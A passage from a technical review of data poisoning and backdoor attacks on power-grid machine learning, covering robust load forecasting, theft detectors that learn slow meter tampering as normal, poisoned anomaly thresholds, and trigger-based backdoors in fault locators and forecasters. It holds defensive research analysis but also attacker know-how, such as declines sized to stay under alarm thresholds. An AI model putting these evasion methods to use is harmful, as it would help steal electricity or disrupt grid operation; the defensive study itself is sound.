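The 2022 model has the same weakness. When the attack changed 70% of loads by an average of +50%, the model's error rose as the changes became more uniform. The MAPE was 6.59% when the changes had a standard deviation of 150 percentage points, 9.58% at 50 points, and 28.25% at 25 points, close to the 32.43% of linear regression. Luo and colleagues conclude that their model's error stays below 10% under such an attack, but the 28.25% result contradicts this. A careful attacker would prefer uniform changes, since they also look more natural.

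Luo and colleagues trained the models on New England data from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on data from 2015. When the attack cut 70% of loads by an average of 30%, the 2022 model had a MAPE of 4.86% on the region's total load, compared with 9.41% for L1 and 17.64% for IRLS. Its errors in the eight zones ranged from 5.10% in Maine to 11.78% in Rhode Island. Under the same attack on the 20 GEFCom2012 zones, it was more accurate than L1 in all but two, in one of which its error was 18.42%, against 15.81% for L1.

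### Cleaning with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. For a load history, the input x might be the 24 loads of one day. The encoder g produces the short code g(x), the decoder d turns this back into a daily curve x̂ = d(g(x)), and training minimizes Σ‖x − x̂‖². The short code can represent only common patterns, so x̂ differs greatly from x at an unusual hour. The analyst can replace that hour's load with the rebuilt value or feed the rebuilt curve to the forecaster.

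Suppose the simplest autoencoder has learned that the loads at three times of day are always in the ratio 0.8 : 1 : 1.2, so its code is a single number. On one day the true loads are 80, 100 and 120 MW, but someone lowers the last to 60 MW. The autoencoder rebuilds the day as 61, 77 and 92 MW. The gap is largest at the last hour, so flagging the largest gap identifies the altered load, but the replacement of 92 MW is still 28 MW too low. Feeding the whole rebuilt curve to the forecaster would also replace the two correct loads with values that are too low. If someone instead lowered all three loads by 5%, the ratio would stay the same and the reconstruction would show no error.

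Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues (2022), in *Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning*, combined an autoencoder with two other kinds of neural network to forecast load from an hour to a week ahead. On data from the distribution network of Tabriz, Iran, the combination was more accurate than the methods they compared it with, both with ordinary noise and under a stealthy attack. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from cleaning the data, because the forecasting network changed too. To measure that, a utility should train the same forecaster with and without the autoencoder. It should also train the autoencoder on data from a trusted period, because an autoencoder trained on a poisoned history can learn the poison as a common pattern.

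### What recent studies corrupted

A study of "resilient" forecasting may reveal little about poisoning if its forecaster never learns from false data. *Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection* (Tayseer, Talaat and colleagues, December 2025) presents forecasts for 2,089 smart meters and a detector of false readings. The detector learns from clean readings, summarized in seven statistics such as the mean and standard deviation. The researchers then altered half of the data with scaling, ramping and random changes. The detector flagged 98.6% of the altered samples and none of the genuine ones. With all the attack types combined, it flagged 97.8%.

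Tayseer and colleagues did not retrain the forecasting models on the altered readings, so the study does not measure how well those models withstand poisoning. The reduction of up to 25.6% in forecast error came from grouping similar meters, not from the detector. The researchers leave remedies for detected attacks to future work. A utility would already need a clean history to train the detector as they did. The altered samples the detector missed had small, smooth changes, the kind a patient attacker would choose. The paper gives conflicting dates for its data, which makes the experiment harder to check.

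Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, altered up to 80% of the New England training loads from 2013 and 2014 and forecast unaltered loads from 2015. Their method estimates how much tampering each load contains and subtracts it before refitting. If a residual r is larger than a threshold √δ, the method subtracts r − δ/r, leaving δ/r. With a threshold of 4 MW, a load 26 MW from the fitted line keeps a residual of 0.6 MW, whereas under Huber loss it would influence the fit as much as a load 4 MW away.

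This gradual subtraction addresses a weakness of methods that remove records outright. Song and Wang explain that a bad first fit can make genuine records look like outliers, and a method that discards them may never recover. The TRIM run that got stuck at 108.5 MW is an example. Song and Wang report that their method makes load forecasts substantially more robust, but they give the results under attack only as graphs, and their preprint is unfinished, with placeholder text for its conclusion. These results are weaker evidence than the detailed error tables of Luo and colleagues.

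### Accuracy on clean data

Any loss of accuracy from using a robust method affects a utility's forecasts every day, even if nobody ever attacks them. On annual averages the loss appears to be small. Without an attack, the 2022 model's MAPE averaged 7.06% over 18 GEFCom2012 zones, compared with 7.00% for linear regression and 8.40% for an ordinary support vector model. Song and Wang's method averaged 4.10% over ten New England series, practically the same as the linear benchmark.

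Robust methods may treat genuine peaks at extreme temperatures as outliers, and annual averages can hide the resulting loss of accuracy. Suppose the true load at 35 °C in the five-record history is 150 MW, because air conditioners run all day. This load has no effect on the L1 fit, which forecasts 130 MW, 20 MW too low. Least squares forecasts 142 MW. L1 limits the influence of an extreme load whether it is false or real, so the utility should compare errors on its hottest and coldest days before it adopts a robust method.

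How the data are prepared can also affect a comparison more than the choice of model does. In *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Xing and Kaheh (2026) trained the same LSTM, a neural network for sequences, on the same hourly data in two formats. It explained 63% of the variation in load (R²) when each hour was a separate row, and 97% when it was given continuous windows of past hours. The change moved the LSTM from below to above the separate-row results of two other deep networks, a transformer and a Temporal Fusion Transformer. It still explained less than LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, which reached 99%.

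Xing and Kaheh also report that the LSTM's RMSE fell from 0.140 to 0.002, but much of that drop is probably due to a change of scale. LightGBM explained more of the variation than the LSTM, yet its RMSE was 0.018, nine times higher. That could not happen if both models predicted loads on the same scale. The study included no attacks, but it shows why a test of a cleaning method should keep the inputs, scaling and time windows the same. Otherwise, an apparent gain in robustness may come from better preparation of the data.

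### Attacks designed against the defence

The load-forecasting tests by Luo and colleagues and by Song and Wang alter random hours, so the false loads are spread over all temperatures. Neither study tests an attacker who chooses changes to exploit the robust method. Jagielski and colleagues optimized their false records, but against ordinary regression rather than TRIM. An attacker who knows the defence can do more damage. In the five-record history, for example, one false load cannot move the L1 fit, so the attacker changes two.

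To test for this, an analyst can let the simulated attacker refit the defended model after each trial change and keep the changes that most increase its error. A full search would take too long, but a few simple patterns cover the main weaknesses. The analyst can lower the load in most of the hottest hours by the same percentage, shift every load slightly, or alter loads and temperatures together. For each pattern, the analyst should compare the defended model with ordinary regression on the same altered history and record the signed error of each on trusted hot and cold days. If both models make the same error at the peak, the utility needs better evidence about those hours, which a different loss function cannot supply.

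## Keeping theft detectors and anomaly baselines from learning the attack as normal

A theft detector's mistakes can stay hidden, whereas a utility can check a load forecast against the actual load. If the detector misses a thief, nobody inspects the meter, and the thief's readings enter the next training set as examples of honest use. The retrained detector may then miss similar theft. An anomaly detector that learns a baseline doesn't need labels, but if it regularly relearns the baseline from recent readings, the baseline will follow any change that is slow enough.

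Never retraining the detector isn't a solution, because electricity use changes when households buy electric cars, install solar panels or move out. *Evaluation of Online Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a model trained once cannot learn from later readings, so the utility has to build a new one when the statistics of the input data change.

### A decline of 1% a week

Suppose a household uses 28 kWh a day, but its meter records 1% less each week than the week before. After 26 weeks the meter records only 77% of true consumption (0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.77), although each week's reading is close to the last. Two detectors each raise an alarm when recorded consumption is more than 10% below a reference level. The first uses a rolling baseline, the average of the previous four weeks. The second uses a fixed reference, the average before the decline began.

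| Week | Recorded use, kWh a day | Gap to the rolling baseline | Gap to the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 26.9 | −2.5% | −3.9% |
| 11 | 25.1 | −2.5% | −10.5% |
| 26 | 21.6 | −2.5% | −23.0% |
| 52 | 16.6 | −2.5% | −40.7% |

The detector with the fixed reference raises an alarm in week 11, but the one with the rolling baseline never does, because its baseline falls with the readings. It would not raise an alarm even if the readings fell by 4% a week, which would leave them at 35% of true consumption after 26 weeks.

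A rolling baseline also adapts to sudden theft. If the readings drop by 23% at once and stay there, the detector raises an alarm for three weeks. By the fourth week, the readings are only 7% below the average and the alarm stops. The utility can prevent this by keeping flagged weeks out of the baseline, but that does not help against the slow decline, which is never flagged.

Adding up the weekly gaps works better. An honest household's gaps should roughly cancel over time, while the slow decline produces a gap of −2.5% every week. If the detector ignores the first percentage point of each gap and adds up the rest, the total passes 15 points in week 12. An honest household's consumption can also fall for weeks in a row, such as when the heating season ends, so the utility should first subtract the average change in similar homes.

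A fixed reference causes false alarms after genuine changes, such as a child leaving home. It also fails if the theft began before the reference period. The utility should therefore choose a period that it can check against a feeder meter or an inspection.

*Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks* (Mashima and Cárdenas, 2012) proposed the first threat model for theft detectors based on data analysis. According to Hidstrand's student summary, *DAT300 paper presentation*, the work also covers contamination attacks, which corrupt the data a detector learns from. The detectors listed in the summary include a simple average, an average that gives recent readings more weight, and a cumulative sum.

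### Thieves labelled as honest customers

In 2021, Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, measured how much false labels harm a theft detector. They used half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months as examples of honest consumption. They then altered copies of these readings to simulate six kinds of theft, in which the meter reports:

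- a constant fraction of the true consumption,
- a fraction that varies over time,
- zero during chosen hours,
- the day's average at every hour,
- a varying fraction of that average,
- the day's readings in reverse order, so that high consumption appears when electricity is cheap.

The fourth and sixth patterns leave the daily total unchanged, so they save money only if the price varies over the day. Comparing daily totals with the feeder meter would miss both.

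The researchers poisoned the training data by labelling simulated thefts as honest for 10%, 20% or 30% of customers. They also trained a separate detector for each customer and poisoned the same shares of that customer's samples. The table shows the results without poisoning and with 30% poisoning.

| Detector | Detection rate, clean | Detection rate, poisoned | False-alarm rate, clean | False-alarm rate, poisoned |
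|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one per customer | 79.1% | 62.0% | 19.4% | 35.1% |
| Random forest, shared | 82.2% | 66.8% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Autoencoder, one per customer | 92.0% | 76.7% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Autoencoder, shared | 94.1% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 18.4% |
| Averaging ensemble, shared | 94.6% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| Sequential ensemble, shared | 95.2% | 92.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

Poisoning lowered the detection rate by up to 17 percentage points. Detectors trained on all customers did better than those trained on one, both with and without poisoning. The researchers' own design, the sequential ensemble, lost only 1 to 3 points, while the averaging ensemble, which runs similar networks side by side, lost 13. The sequential ensemble passes the output of an autoencoder to a recurrent network, which looks for patterns over time, and then to a final layer that makes the decision.

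The practical effect is larger than the 3-point loss suggests, because poisoning doubled the ensemble's false-alarm rate. Suppose a utility checks 100,000 household-days, of which 1,000 involve theft. The clean ensemble would flag 952 of the theft days and 2,871 days without theft, so 25% of its flags would be correct. The poisoned ensemble would flag 922 theft days and 5,742 days without theft, so only 14% would be correct.

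The rise in false alarms is also surprising, because a detector that learns to treat some thefts as honest use should become more lenient and raise fewer false alarms. The way the researchers set the thresholds may explain the rise. For the autoencoder, they used a curve that compares detections with false alarms, which requires correctly labelled thefts. A utility whose labels are wrong could not set the threshold in the same way.

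For detectors that learn from both honest and dishonest examples, the researchers balanced the two classes with generated samples before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some test samples may therefore closely resemble training samples, which would make detection rates look better than they would be on new customers.

Later results cast doubt on how robust the ensemble is. In *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin combined simple theft, evasion and poisoning in equal parts. When these attacks rose from 15% to 50% of the data, a similar ensemble's detection rate fell from 92.7% to 87.6%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 5.5% to 11.2%. The single autoencoder's detection rate fell much more, from 87.1% to 71.3%. Because the attacks were mixed, it is impossible to tell how much of either fall came from poisoning.

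### An attack, or ordinary ignorance of theft?

In Takiddin and colleagues' scenario, these false labels arise when the utility fails to catch a thief and assumes that the customer is honest. They call this a data poisoning attack, although nobody changes a label. Training on the thief's readings poisons the detector even if the thief only wanted a lower bill.

Poisoning rates of 10% to 30% are probably too high to represent thefts that a utility has simply failed to detect. The researchers' detectors miss 6% to 20% of thefts, from which they conclude that, on average, up to 20% of labels may be false. But a miss rate is a share of thieves, not of all customers. If 200 of 10,000 customers steal and the detector misses 20% of them, 40 thieves enter the next training set labelled as honest, about 0.4% of the customers with that label. To reach 10% with the same miss rate, more than a third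 of all customers would have to steal. Even without a detector, a utility that labelled all 200 thieves as honest would have a poisoning rate of only 2%.

The experiment may be milder than a deliberate attack. It spreads the false labels over six kinds of theft, whereas a corrupt inspector could clear 40 customers who all tampered with their meters in the same way. The detector might learn to accept that one pattern while its average detection rate barely changed. An analyst can test for this by mislabeling only one kind of theft and measuring the detection rate for that kind separately.

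Labelling errors can also persist without an attack. On-site inspections are costly and labour-intensive, so utilities try to limit them to customers who are likely to be stealing, according to *RNN-BiLSTM-CRF based amalgamated deep learning model for electricity theft detection*. If utilities use the detector to choose whom to inspect, they will rarely visit the thieves it misses, and those customers' false labels will remain. In federated training, participants may also send false updates, a risk that theft detectors such as *PrivEdge* are designed to limit.

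### How lowered readings widen both thresholds

A detector can also watch a whole neighbourhood instead of individual customers. In 2022, Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned a detector of this kind, which learns from hourly readings of 200 Texas homes in the Pecan Street dataset. It uses no theft labels and works in five steps:

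1. For each hour, it transforms the readings and calculates their harmonic and arithmetic means. It then divides the day's sum of harmonic means by the day's sum of arithmetic means.
2. It averages this ratio for the same day across the training years and sets a margin on either side.
3. It records how far each day's ratio lies outside the margins, or zero if it lies inside.
4. It adds up these distances over a sliding window of days.
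5. It learns an upper threshold from the positive sums and a lower one from the negative sums.

The harmonic mean is more sensitive to small values than the arithmetic mean, so the ratio of the two falls when someone subtracts a fixed amount from many meters. For example, without the transformation, two homes that use 1 and 3 kWh have a harmonic mean of 1.5 and an arithmetic mean of 2, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If both meters record 0.5 kWh too little, the ratio falls to 0.56.

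The training data covered 2014 and 2015. The simulated attacker lowered the April to June 2014 readings of 20% to 70% of the meters by an average of 50 to 300 watts per meter. A reduction of 300 watts is about a quarter of the consumption of a home that uses 28 kWh a day. The attacker needs access to the meters but no knowledge of the detector.

Lowering the readings moved both thresholds outwards, although it would be expected to move only the lower one. Suppose the normal ratio for a day in May is 0.70, and the attack reduces it to 0.60 in 2014 but not in 2015. The two-year average is then 0.65. With a margin of 0.02 on either side, the 2014 value is 0.03 below the accepted range and the genuine 2015 value is 0.03 above it. Over seven such days, the sums are −0.21 and +0.21. The detector treats both sums as normal and moves both thresholds outwards to fit them. The attacker can later lower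 readings, or raise them slightly, with less risk of an alarm.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who changes the stored sums instead of the readings, choosing the sums that most affect the thresholds. A utility therefore needs to protect both the readings and the figures its software derives from them.

### Huber, Cauchy and Tukey losses

Learning a threshold in this detector means fitting a single number τ to the sums. If s is the distance between a sum and τ, the usual squared loss gives a distant sum a strong pull on the threshold. Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced it with two robust losses, each with a scale β. One is the Huber loss described earlier for load histories, with β in place of c. The other is the Cauchy loss:

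Cauchy loss = (β²/2) × log(1 + (s/β)²)

The original formula for the Cauchy loss has no factor of ½, which makes no difference to the fitted threshold. The derivative of a loss, called its influence function, gives the strength of each sum's pull:

Huber influence = s if |s| ≤ β, and β × sign(s) otherwise

Cauchy influence = s/(1 + (s/β)²)

Under Huber loss, the pull stops growing beyond β. Under Cauchy loss, it gets weaker again as the distance increases.

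In a follow-up in 2024, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, used Tukey's loss, whose influence falls to zero at β:

Tukey influence = s(1 − (s/β)²)² if |s| ≤ β, and 0 otherwise

The table shows the pull at three distances, using the studies' β values of 0.0001 for Huber, 0.0002 for Cauchy and 0.0009 for Tukey. Distances and pulls are in units of 0.0001, and the squared loss is s²/2.

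| Distance from the threshold | Squared loss | Huber | Cauchy | Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both studies also weight the distances, counting a sum beyond the threshold more than one inside it. This pushes the threshold outwards and reduces false alarms.

### Undetected losses and false alarms

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the revenue a utility would lose to theft that stays within the poisoned thresholds. If 120 of the 200 meters each record 100 watts too little, the loss at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour is $34.56 a day, or about $3,110 over 90 days. In every comparison they show, the loss was no higher with the Cauchy version than with Huber. The unweighted Cauchy version did best, but the results are in graphs without exact figures.

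The Cauchy version also raises more false alarms. The table shows the expected number of days between false alarms in the two studies. A longer gap is better, and a gap of 364 days can mean that there was only one false alarm.

| Threshold loss | 2022, poisoned meters | 2022, no poisoning | 2024, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, weighted | 334 | 364 | 239 |
| Huber, weighted | 314 | 364 | 234 |
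| Cauchy, weighted | 115 | 45.5 | 117 |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 104 | 45.5 | – |
| Tukey, weighted, ordinary mean | – | – | 232 |
| Tukey, weighted, harmonic mean | – | – | 241 |

With the Cauchy loss, false alarms were more frequent without poisoning, probably because poisoning widens the thresholds. A false alarm every 45.5 days may be acceptable for one community of 200 homes, but a utility that monitors 1,000 such communities would get 22 false alarms a day, compared with fewer than three if each community had one every 364 days. The test data cover only nine months, so small differences in the table mean little.

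The 2024 study used uncleaned data, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022. It also understates the drawback of the Cauchy loss, because it quotes the earlier result of 115 days as if there had been no poisoning, when the correct figure is 45.5 days.

Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee extended the poisoning to two, four and six months, or 8% to 25% of the training samples. Their method, which combines Tukey losses through a harmonic mean, had the lowest undetected loss for every duration. In one example with six months of poisoning, it set the lower threshold at −0.23, compared with −0.32 for the ordinary mean of the same losses, and the threshold closer to zero leaves an attacker less room to go undetected.

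The method's published formula needs clarification before a utility can use it. It selects the threshold with the largest harmonic mean of losses, but a Tukey loss is largest when the threshold is far from the training sums. With β at 0.0009, many thresholds could be far enough from every sum to share the largest mean, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

### False grid measurements

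Operators also train detectors to find false data injection. If such an attack goes unnoticed, the false measurements can enter the training data as examples of normal operation. *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses.

They created ten layouts for each grid size and simulated six months of power at every bus, at 15-minute intervals. The attacks either changed measurements slightly or replayed genuine earlier values. Attacks made up between 0% and 30% of the samples that the detectors learned as normal.

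Their detector is a graph autoencoder, which raises an alarm when its rebuilt measurements differ too much from the originals. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it also uses the map of connections between buses, so it can learn how power at one bus relates to power at its neighbours. These are the detection rates on layouts that the detectors had not trained on:

| Detector | 14 buses, clean | 14 buses, 30% poisoned | 118 buses, clean | 118 buses, 30% poisoned |
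|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 64.2% | 39.7% | 69.3% | 52.2% |
| Sequential ensemble | 82.8% | 69.0% | 87.9% | 78.0% |
| Graph network trained on labels | 89.7% | 79.5% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| Graph autoencoder | 93.2% | 90.0% | 99.1% | 97.5% |

The sequential ensemble lost 10 to 14 points here, compared with only 3 on household readings. A utility should therefore not assume that a design that is robust on one kind of data will be robust on another. The graph autoencoder, too, may not perform as well on real data, since all its test data come from simulations.

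Poisoning raised the graph autoencoder's false-alarm rate on the largest grid from 0.3% to 2.2%. At one decision every 15 minutes, that is about two false alarms a day instead of one every three or four days. The researchers again derived the 30% limit from the miss rates of existing detectors, so it may be far above the rate in a real grid.

### Detectors that absorb an attack most easily

The type of detector matters too. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 anomaly detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed, whose stored sensor measurements resemble those of a power plant. They enlarged the normal training data by 1% to 10% with attack records. In a separate test, they added random noise to genuine records.

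The attack records did the most harm, especially to detectors that judge a measurement by its distance from similar training records or by the number of training records nearby. An attack record in the training data gives later, similar attacks a close neighbour, so they look normal. Four other kinds of detector, including isolation forests and support vector machines, stayed relatively stable, while neural networks were in between. Noise had little effect. A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict its robustness.

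For most of the detectors, the researchers split the data into training and test sets record by record, so an attack record in training could come from almost the same moment as one in the test. This probably exaggerates the harm to detectors that rely on close neighbours. They also added the attack records all at once. The earlier work they cite by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, who attacked neural detectors that keep learning during operation, is more relevant to slow changes.

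### Rules for retraining

A utility can slow the spread of false data into its detectors with four rules.

**Delayed inclusion** keeps new readings out of the detector's training data for a set time. If the rolling baseline in the household example uses only readings more than 26 weeks old, it stays at 28 kWh for the first half-year, and the alarm comes in week 11, as with a fixed reference. A more patient thief could lower the readings by 0.35% a week, which would keep the gap just under 10% and still hide 17% of consumption after a year. The delay also gives inspectors time to find thefts before the detector learns from them, but it means the detector takes half a year to adapt to a new electric car.

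The utility keeps data from a fixed reference period, checked against independent measurements, and compares every new baseline with it. It changes the reference only for a documented reason, such as a new solar connection or a new tenant. Each change should cover only the affected customers, so one mistake does not reset the reference for everyone.

**Random inspections.** The utility inspects some customers at random, however the detector classifies them. If inspectors visit 500 randomly chosen customers whom the detector classifies as honest and find 10 thieves, about 2% of the honest labels are false, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.6%. Experiments could then use this measured rate instead of assumed poisoning rates. A second inspector should revisit some of the homes, because a corrupt inspector could clear a thief in the random sample. Inspectors may also miss tampering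 inside the meter's software, so the true rate could be higher.

If a detection threshold moves too far in one retraining, a person reviews the data before the new version goes into use. The utility also needs a limit on the threshold's total distance from the fixed reference, because a threshold that widens by 5% every month is about 80% wider after a year.

There is less evidence for these rules than for robust detectors and loss functions. Neither the theft-detection experiments by Takiddin and colleagues nor the threshold experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare retraining schedules, inspection policies or limits on threshold movement. Ozbek and colleagues provide indirect evidence on fixed references. They set every detector's threshold using clean, labelled data, yet some detectors still became much worse. Setting the threshold on clean data therefore cannot fully repair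 a model trained on contaminated data.

Utilities may have tested such rules without publishing the results. *EnThM* (2026), which proposes a scheme for verifying meter data at several levels, says that organisations usually withhold the results of practical security tests on power grids.

A utility can compare the rules on its own past readings. An analyst copies two years of data, lowers some customers' readings in the copy by a further 1% each week, and retrains the detector on the usual schedule under each rule. The analyst then records how many weeks pass before the first alarm, how much energy is stolen by then, and how many honest customers are flagged. The test should be repeated with slower declines, because a rule that catches a decline of 1% a week may miss one of 0.3%.

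## Testing a grid model for hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor gives good answers until someone places a particular pattern, the trigger, in its input. An analyst who does not know the trigger can test the model on thousands of genuine inputs and find nothing wrong. By contrast, a theft detector trained on false labels makes mistakes on ordinary readings, so random inspections can eventually expose them.

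### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a model that forecasts a solar plant's noon output is trained on 1,000 noon records. In 30 of them, an attacker has inserted an unusual sequence of wind speeds into the inputs and raised the recorded output by 20 MW. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, and only the wind pattern distinguishes these 30 records from the rest. A flexible model therefore learns to add 20 MW only when the pattern is present.

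Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, derive the general rule for models trained on squared error. If Δ is the false change in a recorded output, the trigger shifts the ideal model's forecast by

E[Δ | x, trigger present]

This is the average false change over training records that share the input x and contain the trigger. If 10 genuine records also contained the same wind pattern, the average over all 40, and therefore the shift, would be 15 MW. An attacker can disguise the trigger, but the false outputs must differ from the true ones on average, or the model won't learn to respond to it. A defender can therefore look for the false outputs instead of the trigger.

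Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because genuine inputs almost never contain the trigger. If the test records come from the same poisoned history, the backdoored model can even score higher than a clean one, because it predicts their false outputs well. Random inputs are also unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If a trigger consists of four readings with 20 possible levels each, there are 160,000 combinations, and 1,000 random inputs have a 0.6% chance of including the trigger.

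The attacker needs access to the training data or the training program to plant the backdoor, and later to the live input to insert the trigger. A utility can stop the attack by blocking access at either stage. But a single compromised feed can provide both kinds of access if it supplies the running forecaster as well as the data historian. Access to the live input already allows an evasion attack, so a backdoor is worth the extra effort only if it gives the attacker more reliable control. In federated learning, a participant can also plant a backdoor through its model updates.

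### Backdoors in fault location and detection

Two figures describe a backdoor in a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker wants a fault locator to report line 1 whenever the trigger is present. If the locator correctly identifies 95 of 100 ordinary faults, its clean accuracy is 95%. If it reports line 1 for 90 of 100 triggered faults on other lines, the attack success rate is 90%.

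Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, simulated faults on a 68-bus test grid and trained three classifiers to choose among 86 fault locations and a normal state. Their attacker poisoned 2% to 10% of the training examples and relabelled them all as faults at location 1. In most tests, the attacker altered a single input value in each poisoned example. At 10% poisoning, the average attack success rate exceeded 98% for all three classifiers. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.04 percentage points for a fully connected network, 1.8 points for a convolutional network and 9.3 points for a support vector machine.

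The attacker cannot choose the input values freely, because the locator calculates them from measured voltages:

ψ = Y Δu

Here Δu is the change in the bus voltages when the fault occurs, and Y is the admittance matrix, which describes how easily current flows between the buses. The false voltages must agree with the false power readings under the power-flow equations, stay within equipment limits and pass the control room's check for bad data. To change only one value of ψ, an attacker would generally have to alter the voltages at many buses, because the inverse of Y links almost every bus to every other. Bai and colleagues describe how to derive such changes but report no test of the result against a bad-data detector.

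Counting the labels would probably have exposed this attack. The training set held about 1,314 examples in 87 classes, or 15 per class on average. At 10% poisoning, the attacker adds about 130 false examples to location 1, which then has roughly ten times as many as a typical location. Even at 2%, it has nearly three times as many. A utility could also compare the labels with its repair records, since a line crew would know where each fault was.

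Counting labels does not reveal poisoning if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) added triggers to normal operating data and kept its "no fault" label. The model learned to associate the trigger with normal operation, so it later classified faults containing the trigger as normal. They used simulated data from a 123-bus feeder and poisoned 10% to 40% of the training samples. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a clean model. A utility with no clean model for comparison would not notice the difference.

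Jean and Kuniyilh give weaker evidence than Bai and colleagues. They show the trigger's effect only in graphs and do not check whether the triggered measurements obey the power-flow equations. Their attacker also trains the trigger generator together with the fault detector, so access to stored data alone would not be enough to carry out the attack. Neither study tests a defence.

Kamal and colleagues, by contrast, poisoned a classifier of grid events without a trigger. The classifier works on synchrophasor data, which are precisely time-stamped measurements of voltage and current. This kind of poisoning causes errors on ordinary events, so an analyst can look for it with correctly labelled test data.

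### Backdoors in forecasting models

A backdoored forecasting model produces a false curve rather than a false label. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the first such attack on models that forecast several series at once. The attack writes a four-step trigger into chosen series and replaces the next seven steps with the attacker's pattern. On data from an electricity transformer, the backdoored model's forecasts had an average distance of 1.41 from this pattern, compared with 2.58 for a clean model. Its average error on clean inputs was 1.14, lower than the clean model's 1.25, so a utility that compared only these errors would have preferred the backdoored model.

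The study's poisoning rate understates how much data the attack changes. Lin and colleagues poisoned 30% of the series at 3% of the time stamps, but the attack at each time stamp alters 11 values. In a year of hourly data, 3% is 263 attacks, which change up to 2,893 hours, or a third of each affected series. If the attacks are evenly spread, every 24-hour training example from an affected series contains at least one false value. A utility comparing poisoning rates from different studies should therefore check how many stored values each attack changes.

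*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the false forecast from 12 steps to 720 and reports that the attack still works when only 1% of the training samples are poisoned. The average error on clean inputs rose by 0.7%. However, the attacker runs the training platform and can change the training procedure as well as the data. The result should concern utilities that outsource training, but it does not show what an attacker could do by editing only the data historian.

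A forecast can resemble the attacker's pattern by chance, so measuring an attack's success takes more care than with a classifier. Obioma and colleagues count an attack as successful if the triggered forecast is closer to the attacker's pattern than to the true values. They subtract the same model's success rate without the trigger and call the difference the implanted effect. The table shows their averages over five datasets and six kinds of forecaster. In TDBA, another attack, the false pattern can start later in the forecast.

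| Measure | BackTime | TDBA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the trigger | 79.5% | 54.0% |
| Success rate of the same model without the trigger | 15.1% | 35.5% |
| Implanted effect, percentage points | 64.4 | 18.5 |
| Success rate of a clean model with the trigger | 23.0% | 48.9% |
| Effect of the trigger on a clean model, percentage points | 11.5 | 20.7 |

A tester needs models trained on clean data to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary evasion. TDBA's triggers succeed 54% of the time on poisoned models but also 49% of the time on clean ones, so most of that success is ordinary evasion. BackTime's triggers work far better on poisoned models than on clean ones, which is evidence of a real backdoor.

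### GridTroj: choosing errors for their operational harm

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents GridTroj, an attack that chooses the false forecast by its effect on the operator's decisions. The researchers simulated three tasks on standard feeders with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses: voltage control, economic dispatch, and a combination of the two that also schedules electric-vehicle charging. The models forecast the output of small generators, and optimization software used the forecasts to make decisions, which the researchers then applied to the true values.

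The table shows the average gap from the best possible result. A gap of 0.1 means the quantity the operator tries to minimize was 10% above its optimum.

| Task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.462 | 0.599 | 0.873 |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| Combined task | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.199 | 0.278 |

In voltage control, the operator minimizes line losses plus a penalty for voltages outside the permitted range, so the gap there is not a rise in cost. The share of voltages outside the range rose from 0.12% to 0.80%. In one example of the combined task, the backdoored model forecast too much solar power. The batteries did not charge enough beforehand, so the operator had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not limit vehicle charging,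 the optimization software found no workable schedule.

Chen and colleagues do not report the overall poisoning rate. They say that the attacker alters three of seven input variables, and that half of the poisoned samples resemble the attacker's target while the other half differ from it as much as possible. They call the changes minimal, but without the overall rate, readers cannot compare the attack with the 1% to 10% rates in the fault-location study or judge how much data access it requires.

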